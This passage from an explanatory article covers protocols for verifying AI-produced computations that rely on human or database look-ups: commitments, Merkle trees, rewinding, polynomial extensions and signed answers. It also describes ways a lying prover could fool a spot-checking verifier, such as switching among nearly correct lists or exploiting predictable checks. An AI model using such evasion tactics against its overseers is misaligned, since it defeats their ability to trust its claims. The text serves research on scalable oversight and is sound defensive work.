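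Proving each level of look-ups from the level before could let the prover cheat. The final majority is robust, but each second look-up depends on a single name. Many lists of parents are almost correct, and the prover could use whichever one suited the current spot check.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover commit to its lists at the start. In one protocol, the prover sends a checksum for each level's list, which is a shorter string calculated from that list. Any two different lists that are close enough to the correct one have different checksums, so the prover can't switch between them. With *d* levels, the verifier makes about *d*/ε look-ups, ignoring logarithmic factors.

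The checksum must be longer if the list may contain more errors. A verifier can shorten the checksum by using a smaller ε than the computation would allow, but it must then make more look-ups. For a computation with a million look-ups, an ε of 1/1000 allows 1,000 errors, and 1/ε is also 1,000.

Another protocol uses a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the entries, then hashes pairs of the results, and repeats this until one short string is left. It sends that string to the verifier. It can later prove that any entry belongs to the tree by revealing the entry and about 20 intermediate hashes. The prover also gives a short proof that it knows a full list matching the tree, that each look-up in the list follows from the earlier answers, and that the list leads to the claimed output.

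The verifier then checks 2/ε random entries against the register. If more than a fraction ε of all entries are wrong, the chance that it finds no error is at most 13.5%, and repeating the protocol lowers that chance. An entry that names a false parent counts as an error, but an entry that truthfully reports that parent's accounts does not. Robustness ensures that a false conclusion requires many false entries, so the verifier doesn't have to trace each chain back.

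### Security against any liar or only against bounded ones

The checksum protocol is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. The Merkle tree protocol is secure only against provers that can't find two inputs with the same hash, because a prover that could would be able to change its list after committing to it. But the Merkle tree protocol has a fixed number of rounds, and its verifier does much less work.

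The weaker guarantee assumes that the AI has limited computing power, as every real system does. It also assumes that nobody finds a fast attack on the hash function. AI systems have become good at finding such attacks, so the weaker guarantee may not be enough. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard logical formulas are to solve. If correct, these results would also lead to a much faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

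Their own protocol uses rewinding instead of hashes. Before asking for each entry, the verifier restores the prover to the moment when it committed to its list, so the prover can't base its answer on the other questions, however much computing power it has. Rewinding can also keep copies of a debater from learning about the rest of a debate.

Guan and colleagues tested this protocol with a program that judges handwritten digits from six pixels, like the judge in the 2018 experiment. The computation collected up to 67 million of the program's verdicts on one picture and took the majority. The verifier typically queried between 74 and 80 verdicts, whatever the total, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, verifying took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, but proving took about 60 times as long. Guan and colleagues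 selected only pictures with robust majorities.

### Turning a register into a polynomial

Chen and colleagues' other approach doesn't need robustness. It extends the register so that it does have a value at points such as (5, 10). Let *v*(*b*) be the record with binary number *b*, with 1 for late and 0 for on time. The extension is

*v̂*(*r*) = Σ_b *v*(*b*) · Π_i (*r*ᵢ*b*ᵢ + (1 − *r*ᵢ)(1 − *b*ᵢ))

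where the sum covers all records and the product covers the digits of *b*. If *r* is the number of a real record, the product is 1 for that record and 0 for every other, so the formula returns the record itself.

For four companies with records 1, 0, 1 and 1, the formula simplifies to 1 − *r*₂ + *r*₁*r*₂, which equals 41 at (5, 10). If company 01's record changes from 0 to 1, the formula becomes 1 everywhere. Modulo 97, the two formulas differ at 9,216 of the 9,409 points, so a check at one random point would reveal the change about 98% of the time. A dishonest prover therefore can't hide a false record by altering a single answer. With such an extension, the classical theorem IP = PSPACE also holds again.

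To prove its output, the prover constructs two polynomials, *G* and *F*. *G*(*i*) is the number of the *i*th record it looked up, and *F*(*i*) is the answer to that look-up. If all the answers are right, *F*(*z*) = *v̂*(*G*(*z*)) for every *z*, not just when *z* is the number of a look-up. The prover commits to *F* and *G* and proves that these look-ups and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier picks a random point *u*, has the prover reveal *F*(*u*) and *G*(*u*), and makes one query to check that *F*(*u*) = *v̂*(*G*(*u*)).

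Two different polynomials can agree at no more points than their degree. For a million look-ups in a register with 20-digit binary numbers, the degree is about 20 million. If *u* is one of 2¹²⁸ possible values, a false answer goes undetected with probability about 6 × 10⁻³². The verifier could also check whether the number of late companies is odd or even. But because the protocol uses commitments, it is secure only against liars with limited computing power.

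The single query may also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle can give the value of *v̂* at any point, but *v̂*(5, 10) is a weighted sum of every record in the register, and someone the verifier trusts has to calculate it. This is worthwhile if the computation being proved makes many more look-ups than there are records, for example because it follows long chains of ownership, but not if it reads each record once.

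### A database that signs its answers

In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) describe a simpler service, in which the database owner digitally signs every answer together with the question. The prover then gives a short proof that it ran the computation correctly with properly signed answers. Altering a record would require forging a signature, so the computation doesn't have to be robust and the verifier makes no look-ups. Anyone can check the proof later, and the prover can extend it as the computation continues.

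Without signatures, Goldwasser and Kalai can still produce such proofs for robust computations, but the verifier must keep secret which answers it will check. If a prover could predict the checks, it could choose a register in which the few checked companies filed late and almost all the others didn't. Because of this attack, no deterministic verifier with few look-ups and short public parameters can check such proofs publicly, even for a majority vote.

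Signatures suit a register because the prover has to make the look-ups anyway. With human judgement, they would save no work, since a person would have to make and sign all million judgements. In debate and in the spot-checking protocols, the model can predict most of those judgements.

### How robustness differs from stability

Robustness is closely related to stability, the condition in the drug example. Li and colleagues point out that an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε. This follows from giving each of its *ℓ* answers a weight of 1/(ε*ℓ*), so that the weights add up to 1/ε. Changing the output requires reversing more than ε*ℓ* answers, and together those answers weigh more than 1.

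A computation can have low sensitivity without being robust. A proof that fails at exactly one of its million steps has a sensitivity of only 1, but a single wrong answer about that step would reverse the conclusion.

Chen and colleagues also fix the entire computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues fix only the aggregator and the number of levels and let Alice choose the subclaims during the debate.

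For example, three levels of votes among 99 studies involve 99³, or 970,299, judgements. If every vote has a two-thirds majority, 17³, or 4,913, wrong judgements (about 0.5%) can overturn the result. Spot checks on the whole computation then need about 900 human answers to catch a false result 99% of the time. The sampling protocol needs 268, and Alice answers about 80,000 subclaims instead of predicting every judgement. The protocol also hardly needs a second AI system, since Bob only solves a linear program and picks at random, which the judge's own computer could do.

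The verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocols also has to assume robustness without checking it. If 499,999 of the million companies filed late, two false entries are enough to create a majority, and spot checks will almost certainly miss them. In the sampling protocol, Bob can see from Alice's answers that her majority is too narrow.

### Could human judgement have the right structure?

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. This requirement is reasonable for a review of many studies, but a long proof can be both correct and fragile.

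One proposal for making more tasks robust is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes but not against a liar. Suppose a proof has a million steps, all of which must hold, and nine people judge each step. A prover can hide a wrong step by falsifying five of the nine answers about it, which is less than one in a million of all the answers. To make the conclusion robust, the prover would need more independent reasons for it, which asking more people about each step does not provide.

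The polynomial approach looks much less promising for human judgement, because no person can supply the polynomial's values at points that aren't real questions. If questions are 1,000 bits long, each of those values depends on the person's answers to all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions. The degree is not a problem, since the extension formula works for any yes-or-no function and here gives a polynomial of degree at most 1,000.

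Chen and colleagues hope to extend their method to oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If a simple polynomial predicted people's answers well, the verifier could evaluate it at any point without asking anyone. The proof would guarantee only what the polynomial predicts, so the verifier would need some other reason to believe people would agree.
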